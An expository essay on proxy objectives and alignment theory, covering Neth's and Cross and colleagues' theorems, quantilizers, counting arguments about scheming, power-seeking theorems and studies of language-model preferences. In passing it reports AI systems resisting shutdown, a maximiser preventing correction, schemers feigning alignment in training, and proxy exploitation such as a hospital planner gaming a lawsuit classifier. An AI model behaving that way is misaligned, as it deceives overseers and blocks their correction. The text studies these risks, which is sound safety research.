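Neth's first objection to the compactness condition is that it doesn't guarantee harm. The happiness-and-beauty model satisfies the condition, but an agent that starts at (2, 2) still improves the world when the lower bound is zero. The theorem shows only that optimisation would be harmful if some lower bound were low enough.

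Neth's second objection is that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a floor. If true utility can never fall below zero, every feasible state has a true utility of at least −1. The set of feasible states at or above that level is then the whole feasible set, which isn't compact because lowering a component always uses fewer resources, so the set extends downwards forever. But a proxy can clearly cause harm even if things can't get infinitely bad. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function whose values stay between 0 and 1. The new function ranks the states exactly as before and the agent still ends in the same corner, but compactness fails.

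The second objection is partly about what the theorem should show. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to show that true utility could become arbitrarily low, which is impossible if it has a lower bound. Neth wants to know when optimising a proxy leaves people worse off, which can happen even with a lower bound.

Neth proposes two other conditions. The first, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one omitted component above its lower bound. In such a state, some resources go to something the proxy leaves out. By the first theorem, the agent ends in a state where none do, so that state can't maximise true utility. Neth compares the components to people bargaining over limited resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. He thinks it plausible that a fair settlement would give something to at least one of the others.

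Minimal Balance can fail even when compactness holds. In another of Neth's examples, the proxy is y, true utility is x + 2y, neither component can fall below zero, and the cost limit is

2^(x + 3) + 2^y ≤ 20

The omitted component x uses eight times as many resources as y at the same level and is worth half as much. The best feasible state has no x, so an agent that ignores x loses nothing.

Even when Minimal Balance holds, the agent may improve on the starting point, as it does from (2, 2). A stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, rules this out. It holds if some omitted component starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that component at its lower bound is worse than the start. Together with the first theorem, it implies that optimising the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it would have been without the agent. With a lower bound of zero, the condition fails at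 (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25.

Both conditions require less of true utility than compactness does. For Minimal Balance, people need to know only which states are best, and for Actual Balance they need only a ranking of states. Neither condition specifies the size of the loss.

However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem shows that omitted components fall to their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that any state where an omitted component is at its minimum is worse than the present. The case for Actual Balance therefore has to come from outside the model. Neth argues that the world is already fairly well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. That seems right for his university department, where no number of extra papers would make up for losing all significance.

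The conclusion is less clear for an AI that greatly increases what people can afford. Suppose the agent starts at (3, 3) but can raise the budget from 20 to 200. It would end with about 7.64 units of happiness and no beauty, for a true utility of about 7.64. That is better than the 6 it started with, whereas without the larger budget it would have made things worse. Actual Balance fails for any budget above 65. But the agent also falls further short of the best possible state, which has a true utility of about 13.29 under the new budget. If people's values multiplied happiness by beauty, growth wouldn't help, because the agent would still leave no beauty.

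All of these results concern the end of optimisation, and Neth quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. The path to that end matters a great deal in Neth's example. From (3, 3), the agent can first raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, because the starting state doesn't use the whole budget. This brings true utility to 6.58, close to its maximum. The agent could then lower beauty as far as 2 before the world became worse than at the start. But Neth's model doesn't require this route, and on another route true utility could fall from the first step.

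### Including every component with the wrong weights

A proxy that includes every component can still go wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies tradeoff proxies, which rise with every component but may exchange one for another at the wrong rate.

Their theorem uses the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states in which no component can be increased without reducing another. In the happiness-and-beauty model with a lower bound of zero, the frontier is the curve from (4.25, 0) to (0, 4.25). The theorem assumes that the feasible set is bounded, so no component can rise or fall for ever. For any level of true utility below the best possible, some tradeoff proxy is certain to bring true utility down to that level or lower, in the limit of unlimited optimisation, if and only if some state on the frontier has true utility at or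 below that level.

One half of the proof shows that a tradeoff proxy can't reach its maximum away from the frontier, because there the agent could increase one component without reducing the others. So maximizing a tradeoff proxy can't make the world worse than it is at the worst point on the frontier. In the other half, Cross and colleagues show that for any point on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy has a higher value at that point than at any other feasible state.

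They give the example of an AI that manages a restaurant's budget. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for both. It can buy expensive ingredients and serve fewer, better meals, or buy cheap ones and serve more. The frontier includes a state in which the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest. By the theorem, some proxy that gives weight to both meals and satisfaction would still lead the AI to that state.

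Cross and colleagues prove that *some* tradeoff proxy has this bad result, whereas the first theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies to *every* subset proxy, including one that leaves satisfaction out. This difference is important, even though the two results sound equally bad. The three other theorems in Cross and colleagues' paper, about proxies that disagree with true utility in only a limited share of cases, are also existence results.

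The happiness-and-beauty model gives an idea of how wrong the weights have to be. Suppose people weight happiness and beauty equally, but the agent gives happiness more weight. The agent maximises its weighted sum under the original budget of 20, and neither component can fall below zero.

| Weight on happiness, with beauty at 1 | Final happiness | Final beauty | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
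| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

An agent that gives happiness twice the correct relative weight loses less than 3% of the best possible value. Starting from (3, 3), it improves the world as long as its weight on happiness is less than four times its weight on beauty. It removes all the beauty, as an agent with no interest in beauty would, only when the ratio reaches 19 to 1. Even a very small weight on beauty helps when the lower bound is far away. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it that low only if it gave happiness more than 20,000 times the weight of beauty.

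These mild results depend on the curved frontier. Each additional unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before, so even an agent that strongly prefers happiness soon does better by adding beauty. On a straight frontier, a small difference in weights can be enough to make the agent put everything into one component. In one example, people value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b, where neither component can be negative and a + b can't exceed 5. The agent puts everything into b, and people get 5 out of a possible 10. With the same values but Neth's curved frontier, people get about 9.2 out of a possible 10.2. Whether wrong weights are disastrous therefore depends on how quickly the resources needed for each additional unit of a component increase, which is determined by technology and resources, not values.

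Cross and colleagues also ask when a tradeoff proxy could lead to the worst feasible state. This requires a feasible point such that every other feasible point has more of at least one good and less of at least one other. The leftmost and rightmost corners of a tilted rhombus can have this property. No point in the happiness-and-beauty model has it, because such a point would have to be on the frontier, and every state there has more happiness or beauty than (0, 0) and no less of either. Cross and colleagues call the shapes that allow the worst outcome "not terribly natural". They say the same of feasible sets in which no tradeoff proxy can do any harm, such as a world where happiness and beauty each have a separate maximum and don't compete, so that one state has the most of both.

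### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

The most direct remedy for a missing component is to find and maximise true utility. In Neth's framework, this is worthwhile if the utility given up to do this is no greater than the ideal proxy loss, which is about 2.4 units in the happiness-and-beauty model. But somebody would already have to know a good deal about true utility to make that comparison, and the proxy was used because beauty is hard to measure.

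Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that keeps every omitted component at its current level. Any increase in the proxy then also increases true utility, if the proxy values the components it includes correctly. Starting from (3, 3), such a robot would raise happiness to 3.58 and stop, giving people 99% of the best possible value. They admit that such a robot is hard to build, because it has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

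They also consider replacing the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a huge amount of an omitted component for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacted. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted component only to free resources for one that the proxy includes. People can then guarantee an improvement, at least for small changes, by choosing a proxy that contains the components with the highest sensitivity.

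At (4, 2), for example, a small amount of extra resources would produce four times as much beauty as happiness, so people should tell the robot to maximise beauty for a while. True utility rises until both components reach 3.32, and falls if the robot continues past that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can approach the best feasible state if they keep updating a proxy made up of the most and least sensitive components, while the robot leaves all the others unchanged. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and must not prevent them from changing its proxy.

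Neth objects that this remedy assumes away the original problem. To choose the right proxy at each step, people must be able to measure each component when it is needed, along with its sensitivity, which depends on true utility. Someone who could measure all this would have little need for a proxy. Neth still accepts the broader lesson that changing proxies can help. Developers can also use several proxies at once and check that the system does well on all of them, but this won't protect beauty if none of the proxies covers it.

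He prefers the less ambitious strategy of optimising the best available proxy, stopping as soon as things get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This only requires people to notice whether the world is improving or deteriorating, not to measure beauty or know how much anything is worth. But it doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, or even improving on the present one, since the first step might already be harmful.

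Even the direction of change can be hard to measure. Suppose the agent starts at (3, 3), raises happiness to 3.58 and then begins to trade away beauty. People keep nearly all of the gain if they notice the decline at once, but lose all of it if the effects take time to appear and beauty has fallen to 2 before anyone notices. A natural disaster might also make a useful agent look harmful, and unrelated good fortune might make a harmful one look useful. Neth thinks that stopping early is plausible for public policy, although laws and institutions can keep a failing target in place. For an AI, it also depends on whether the system lets people switch it off. He cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

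## From "a bad proxy exists" to "a bad proxy is likely"

Stopping an optimiser early works only if somebody notices the damage in time. Developers would prefer to test an AI before they deploy it, by checking whether its utility function is close enough to true utility. Cross and colleagues ask how strict such a test must be to exclude every disastrous proxy. In their models, an agent that passes the test then optimises the world under ever greater pressure. They call its proxy *catastrophic* if unlimited pressure brings expected true utility down to that of the worst state, whatever the method of optimisation and whatever the starting probabilities, as long as no state starts with a probability of zero.

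### One mistake among a million states

The first model has a finite number of states, which people and the agent each rate from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). The agent passes if the share of states it rates differently from people is no higher than a permitted error rate. Every state counts equally, and so does every difference, however small.

Suppose people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states the same. A catastrophic proxy can then pass unless the permitted error rate is below one divided by the number of states. One such proxy matches people's ratings except that it gives the worst state a perfect rating of 1. It is wrong about only one state, but it rates that state highest. A test that excludes this proxy allows no mistakes, so only true utility can pass.

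Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People rate the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 if only the second makes a needless turn, 0.4 if only the first does, and 0 if both turn, which causes a crash. The agent gives the first three outcomes the same ratings but rates the crash at 1. It is wrong about one state in four, so it passes any test that allows a 25% error rate.

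A junction with 20 two-way switches has 2^20, or 1,048,576, states. To rule out even one bad state, the permitted error rate would have to be below about one in a million. Developers who checked 10,000 states at random would miss a single bad one 99% of the time. But railway engineers would start with the settings that put two trains on the same track, rather than check at random.

The test can be more lenient if people consider some states perfect, because an agent that agrees about even one of them might settle there. A catastrophic proxy must therefore underrate every perfect state and overrate a bad one. If people use at least three different ratings, excluding every such proxy requires a permitted error rate below (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of all states). If a quarter of the settings of the 20 switches were perfect, a test that permitted errors on a quarter of all states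 would exclude every catastrophic proxy.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the definition of "catastrophic" is demanding. An agent whose only mistake was rating a crash at 1 would consider the crash exactly as good as the 262,144 perfect settings. Its proxy still wouldn't count as catastrophic, because some methods of optimisation would lead to a perfect setting, even though another could lead to the crash.

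### A spike at the worst state

The second model replaces the list of states with a continuous space, such as the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. True utility and the proxy both vary continuously and both reach 0 and 1. The test now has two tolerances, α and β. Developers draw states at random from some spread-out distribution, and the agent passes if its rating has a probability of less than β of being wrong by more than α. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass for every true utility function and every positive α and β, however small.

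Suppose α is 0.1. We can build the proxy from true utility by raising every rating below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowering every rating above 0.95 to 0.95. These changes are within the tolerance, and they leave no state at the top of the scale. We then add a thin spike that rises to 1 at a state people rate at 0. A second thin spike, down to 0 at some other state, keeps the proxy on the required scale. If the spikes are thin enough, a test will land on one of them with probability below β. The proxy is now highest at the worst state, and enough optimisation pressure will lead there.

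Developers who knew which state was worst could test it directly. But if they tested only that state, the proxy could still spike right beside it, where true utility is almost as low.

Like Cross and colleagues' theorem about tradeoff proxies, this one is only an existence result. They call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned.

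When the world has many dimensions, however, a spike need not be thin to fill very little of its volume. A ball that touches every face of a 20-dimensional cube fills only about one forty-millionth of the cube. If the worst state is at the centre of such a world, the spike can rise gradually and be almost as wide as the world, and random tests will still almost never land on it. Such an error is less contrived than a narrow spike, but that is no reason to expect training to produce it.

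### What unlimited optimisation contributes

The railway example does not imply a disaster until we specify how strongly the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues describe a *Boltzmann optimiser*, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × rating) and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The number k is the optimisation pressure. At k = 0 the probabilities don't change, and as k grows, the probability concentrates on the state with the highest rating. The table applies this formula to the junction with two switches, starting with equal odds for all four outcomes.

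| Optimisation pressure (k) | Probability of a crash | Expected true utility | Expected true utility if the agent rated the crash correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

At k = 1, the agent with the faulty rating does about as well as someone setting the switches at random. The theorem describes what happens as k grows without limit, beyond the table's last row.

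The equal starting odds matter too, since a junction where a quarter of outcomes are crashes is already terrible. Suppose instead that the crash starts with a probability of one in a million and the other three outcomes are equally likely. Expected true utility is then 0.67 at the start, 0.87 at k = 10, and 0.90 at k = 50. It doesn't fall back to its starting level until k is about 117, and by k = 150 it is 0.08. The agent has the same faulty rating as before, but it now improves the railway over a long range of pressures before causing a disaster, so its record up to k = 50 would look excellent.

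When there are many states, a single error is hard to catch but also hard for the agent to exploit. Suppose the junction has 20 switches, the agent rates one crash at 1 and everything else at 0.9, and all settings start out equally likely. The crash becomes more likely than not only when the pressure k reaches about 139. This protection grows slowly, since each extra switch adds only about 7 to the pressure needed, while it halves the error rate the test can allow.

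These figures can't show whether a real AI system would be dangerous, because Cross and colleagues don't connect k to any measurement of a real system. They suggest only that k would increase as an agent becomes more powerful, perhaps by improving itself.

Because the harm comes from extreme pressure, they recommend designs that limit that pressure instead of relying only on training before deployment. Their example is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from a top-rated fraction of the available actions, such as the top 1%, instead of always taking the highest-rated one. With a 1% fraction, no action is more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a random choice among all of them. At the junction with 20 switches, the agent rates one crash too highly. A maximiser would choose that crash every time, while this quantilizer would choose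 it about once in 10,500 decisions.

A quantilizer is only as safe as the set of actions it draws from. If it picked from the top half of the four outcomes at the small junction, it would be equally likely to choose a safe passage or a crash, and expected true utility would be 0.45, slightly worse than with random switches. Small risks also accumulate, so after 10,000 decisions at the large junction, the probability of at least one crash would be about 61%. The quantilizer also gives up some of the benefit of optimising, because it is as likely to choose the ten-thousandth best setting as the best one. Cross and colleagues see another possible advantage in that people might find such a system easier to redirect once they discover a mistake, whereas a utility maximiser could try to prevent the correction.

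### How the mistakes are distributed

Working out how likely a catastrophe is would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Cross and colleagues don't include one in their models, but they say they would like to see this extension.

The small junction shows how much the choice of distribution matters. Suppose training gets exactly one of the four ratings wrong, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and the agent then optimises without limit. If the wrong rating is never off by more than 0.1, the agent never causes a crash. If the wrong rating can be any number from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the agent causes a crash 2.5% of the time, because the wrong rating has to be the crash's (one chance in four) and has to be above 0.9 (one chance in ten). If training inverts the rating, so that 0 becomes 1 and 0.9 becomes 0.1, the agent causes a crash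 25% of the time, even though it passes the same test in all three cases.

With more states, failure can become almost certain. Suppose people rate no setting of the 20 switches above 0.9, and training gives 30 of the settings random ratings from 0 to 1. That is an error rate of about three in 100,000. There is a 96% chance that at least one of the random ratings is above 0.9, which would make the agent's highest-rated setting one of the 30 errors. An agent that picks its highest-rated setting would then do roughly as well as one that picks at random, and if most settings cause crashes, it will probably cause one.

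The result depends on the mistakes being unrelated to how good a setting really is, so that a terrible setting is as likely as a good one to get a very high rating. If mistakes tend to be small, or if the agent overrates only settings that are already fairly good, the same number of mistakes does little harm. These cases lead to opposite conclusions about how likely failure is, but the permitted error rate doesn't distinguish between them.

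### Complex values as an improbable draw

A distribution that favours simple functions is a natural candidate for the missing one. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning generally has this bias. But simplicity depends on the programming language, and they point out that one can make any particular function as probable or improbable as one likes by choosing the language. To get a useful result, we would need to know something about which functions are simple for the training process.

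One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump used such a distribution to connect the complexity of value with the difficulty of alignment. The process that gives an advanced AI its values will make some values more probable than others. Nobody knows how to direct that process towards a specific set of values, and without direction it probably makes complex values less probable. Since human values are complex, the AI is unlikely to end up with them.

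Another participant replied that complexity hardly matters to this argument. If it takes N bits to specify a function, there are 2^N strings of that length, and the developers are hoping to hit a particular one by luck. A goal that takes only 100 bits would come up less than once in 10^30 draws. With Yudkowsky's placeholder of 13,333 bits for human values, the odds are about one in 10^4,014. On these premises, an AI would be unlikely to share our values even if they were very simple.

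The same person suggested a version in which complexity does matter because developers can control only part of the outcome. If they could fix 1,000 bits, they could specify the 100-bit goal completely but would still rely on luck for more than 12,000 bits of human values.

Both calculations assume the phone number rule, under which a goal with one wrong bit is worthless. If many slightly different functions would be good enough, the odds improve, and how much they improve depends on how fragile value is.

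The reply's more important objection is that training doesn't work like this draw. Machines already learn to compute very complex functions, including judgements about human values. The remaining problem, as in the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky, is getting an AI to adopt such a function as its own values, and the first participant agreed. A random draw therefore isn't a good model of what training can teach a system to compute, but it might still describe how a system gets its goals, if developers have as little control over them as the argument assumes.

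A third commenter proposed a different role for complexity. Some complex strategies might consist of behaving well during training and pursuing another aim later, and training might find them only once it explores strategies above some level of complexity. The danger would then depend on the most complex thing developers try to teach, which is probably not ordinary morality. Inventing molecular nanotechnology, for example, seems harder than learning not to throw somebody's mother out of a burning building. Under this model, the AI would rescue the mother exactly as people wished while they had power over it, unlike a literal-minded genie.

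### Counting goals

A related argument is based directly on the number of possible goals. Carlsmith describes it in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later. According to this argument, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any goal, because whatever it ultimately wants, it has a reason to perform well for now. There are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

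Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A neural network must compute a fairly specific function to answer new questions correctly, whereas one that has only memorised its training data could do anything on them. There are more functions of the second kind, so by the same reasoning training should produce networks that memorise. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. The network learned to add even though practically all of those functions are useless on the remaining problems.

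A network can fit its training data and still fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an added incentive to do badly on examples held back from training. Belrose and Pope report that these "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, and that they were often very similar to networks that worked. In one case, ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data in a region full of bad networks that scored below 53%, where chance was 50%. The poisoned networks are a real counterpart to the proxy with the spike. They fit the training data and are close to good networks, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

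Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only possibilities are that an event happens or that it doesn't, every event has a 50% chance. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a LessWrong post from 2026, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one chooses the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one chooses the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure,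 as with the three ways of getting a rating wrong at the railway junction.

Some readers of Belrose and Pope's essay replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Counting these settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise. The same readers thought that most goals would still be misaligned under any reasonable weighting, and that good performance in training couldn't rule these goals out, because a schemer with any of them would perform well. A sceptic replied that once every possibility has a weight, the conclusion depends on the weights rather than on the number of possibilities. For example, if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its chance of landing heads is wrong, but a guess of about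 0.6 is very safe.

Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He accepts that the same reasoning would have given substantial weight to memorisation, but doesn't think this was unreasonable before the evidence came in. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. Suppose you then learn that Bob recently played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. You can conclude that he likes golf, but it isn't clear that you should change your guess about dinner.

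On this view, the success of neural networks is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes them generalise also makes them avoid scheming. If the cause is a bias towards simplicity, it is unclear whether training would favour schemers, because a schemer's goal could be very simple but the strategic reasoning it needs adds complexity. Carlsmith says that direct evidence about the biases of training could quickly outweigh any counting argument, and that he would happily give such arguments less attention if that evidence were available.

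Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue that scheming requires a network to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with it, while networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly. The parody doesn't support a figure that low, because refuting the step from "more numerous" to "more likely" leaves the probability of scheming open.

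An argument against scheming also doesn't rule out proxy failure, as one of Belrose and Pope's own examples shows. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for a number of plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest predicted risk. They argue that with more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but would not turn to blackmailing the administration or hacking its own server. This isn't scheming, but it is a bad outcome caused by maximising an imperfect score too hard, and they expect it to happen as the search gets larger.

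The evidence from addition has a similar limit. New problems of the same kind as the training examples are like the random tests in Cross and colleagues' models, and a network can do well on them and still be wrong about rare cases that a strong optimiser would seek out. Belrose and Pope also cite findings that performance in training predicts performance on fairly different data. These findings make unrelated, scattered errors less plausible, but they still come from cases that people chose for tests rather than cases a powerful optimiser would choose.

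*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a middle position, that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space one might draw from, unless one built very specific information into the draw. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an analogy. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs, but it is not that hard to set up a selection process that favours legs. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up one that favours not killing people.

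### Averaging over goals in the power-seeking theorems

The same issue arises in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), where Alexander Turner and his co-authors prove that most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path to a choice of three. If the four final states have different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign those rewards. In 18 of them the best state is on the right, so three-quarters of the goals favour going right. The paper generalises this to larger environments with suitable symmetries by swapping a reward function's rewards among the states and counting how many of the resulting functions make it optimal to keep more options available.

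The word "most" therefore refers to a count of rearranged reward functions, and training doesn't choose among them at random. The theorems also concern agents that act optimally, which trained systems may not do, and keeping options open is much less than taking power away from people. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind don't establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, finds that even if an agent's desires were selected at random, it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and having more choices later, but would have no such general bias towards acquiring resources or improving itself. He concludes that this supports predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. Turner has since criticised counting arguments about AI goals and cautioned against treating his results on optimal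 behaviour as evidence about what trained systems will do.

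## How trained systems compare with the models

Carlsmith thought direct evidence about training could quickly outweigh any counting argument. Researchers now have some such evidence, and it bears on four assumptions that toy models of value share: that somebody gives the agent a formula for value, that the agent maximises a single utility function, that one component can be wrong while the rest are right, and that optimising a proxy helps at first and then does harm.

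### How developers specify values now

Developers train a language model to predict text, then use examples and ratings to change how it responds. They don't give it a formula like "happiness + beauty". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers also use language models as raters, often with a written list of criteria.

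Some developers also describe what they want in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that the document includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but favours principles over rigid rules. Anthropic uses it to produce training examples and rank responses. The company says in its announcement that explaining its reasons makes good values more likely to develop, but admits that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec.

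A constitution is closer to the short pointer in the Outcome Pump debate than to a utility function. A word like "honest" is useful in a constitution only because the model has already learned from human writing what people mean by it. Barnett's argument relied on this ability.

RLHF does involve a kind of formula, since the reward model scores every answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains that a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern lets designers represent preferences as numbers, but only under assumptions that human ratings may not meet. For example, people's preferences can depend on how a screen displays the choices. In that case, the reward model may have no exact true utility function to approximate, although every toy model assumes one.

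The reward also doesn't have to become the model's goal. During training, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the network's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The network doesn't need to represent the score, and once training ends there is usually no score. Training strengthens whatever in the network led to high-scoring answers. That could be a desire for high scores, a desire to please the reader, or a collection of habits with no goal behind them. If all of these produce the same answers in training, the score can't be used to tell them apart, just as correct labels couldn't be used to tell the honest agent from the imitator in Friedl and colleagues' example.

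The best evidence on this comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models from ten providers and made each one carry out the tasks it chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so a model that simply wanted what its training rewarded would have no obvious reason to avoid it.

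In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them preferred questions that called for the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, but this doesn't rule out training as the cause. A model trained to be accurate might avoid a long list because it gives more chances for mistakes, and it might prefer the text it writes most readily because it was originally trained to predict text. The models also preferred questions where they could be very helpful and avoided those where an answer might cause harm, as their developers intended.

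The assumption that somebody gives the agent its values doesn't literally describe current language models. The reward is still a proxy that can differ from what people want, and the dispositions that training produces can also differ from the reward. These two errors could partly cancel or make each other worse, and a toy model with a single proxy doesn't distinguish them.

### Whether one utility function describes what they do

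A well-known argument claims that advanced AI will maximise expected utility however it gets its values. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. Someone could charge it a penny for each exchange and leave it with the apple it started with, three pence poorer. A mathematical theorem shows that an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences obey four rules:

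- It can compare any two options.
- Its preferences don't go round in circles.
- Its preference between two options stays the same when both carry an equal chance of some third outcome.
- If it ranks three options, it will give up the middle one for a gamble between the other two when the odds of the best are good enough, but not when they are bad enough.

The argument is that agents that break these rules can lose money and get nothing in return, and that developers will work hard to make AI too competent to do this.

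Each step has problems. Philosophers have found ways to exploit agents that break the first three rules, but not the fourth. An agent that breaks the fourth might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest chance of some outcome, which may be strange but doesn't guarantee a loss. A competent agent may also have little reason to remove every inconsistency. It loses money only if somebody knows its preferences and is willing and able to exploit them, and perfect consistency takes computation that could be more useful elsewhere. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies survive fierce competition.

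Even if the argument worked, it would not help predict what an AI would do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The agent that lost three pence might have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Predicting behaviour requires a further assumption about the utility function. In a toy model, the assumption is that utility depends on a few quantities in the world and that the agent always wants more of them. This does not follow from any theorem about consistent preferences. A weaker claim survives, that pressure to be competent will make systems more consistent, especially in situations they often meet.

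Researchers can test this claim. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which the model would prefer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

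Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle like the one with the fruit. If a model chose by flipping a coin, the figure would be 25%. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results.

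Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which nobody had intended.

These results are evidence that the models rank options consistently, but it is less clear whether they act on those rankings. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time. The format of the main test also makes some fit to a utility model unsurprising. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a language model must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), its choice rule is exactly a standard utility model from economics. It is more informative to test whether the same utilities hold when the questions change. In that paper's tests,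 the main failures came from details of the questions that should make no economic difference.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it performs. They repeated the ranking exercise with seven models and could predict 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome the writer had been offered. The table shows the results and those of three other changes to the prompt.

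| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the work from the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did better work when the prompt asked for it, but not when it offered an outcome they had ranked highly in return. The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. A model may have doubted that any sponsor would save lives because of its essay, so the result doesn't show that models have no goals. But extra effort had almost no downside, so an agent that maximised the fitted utilities would have made it unless it was sure the offer was false. Harmful outcomes did make the work worse, but Zhou and Ackerman didn't use the models' own rankings to choose them. They picked causes that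 developers had probably trained models to oppose.

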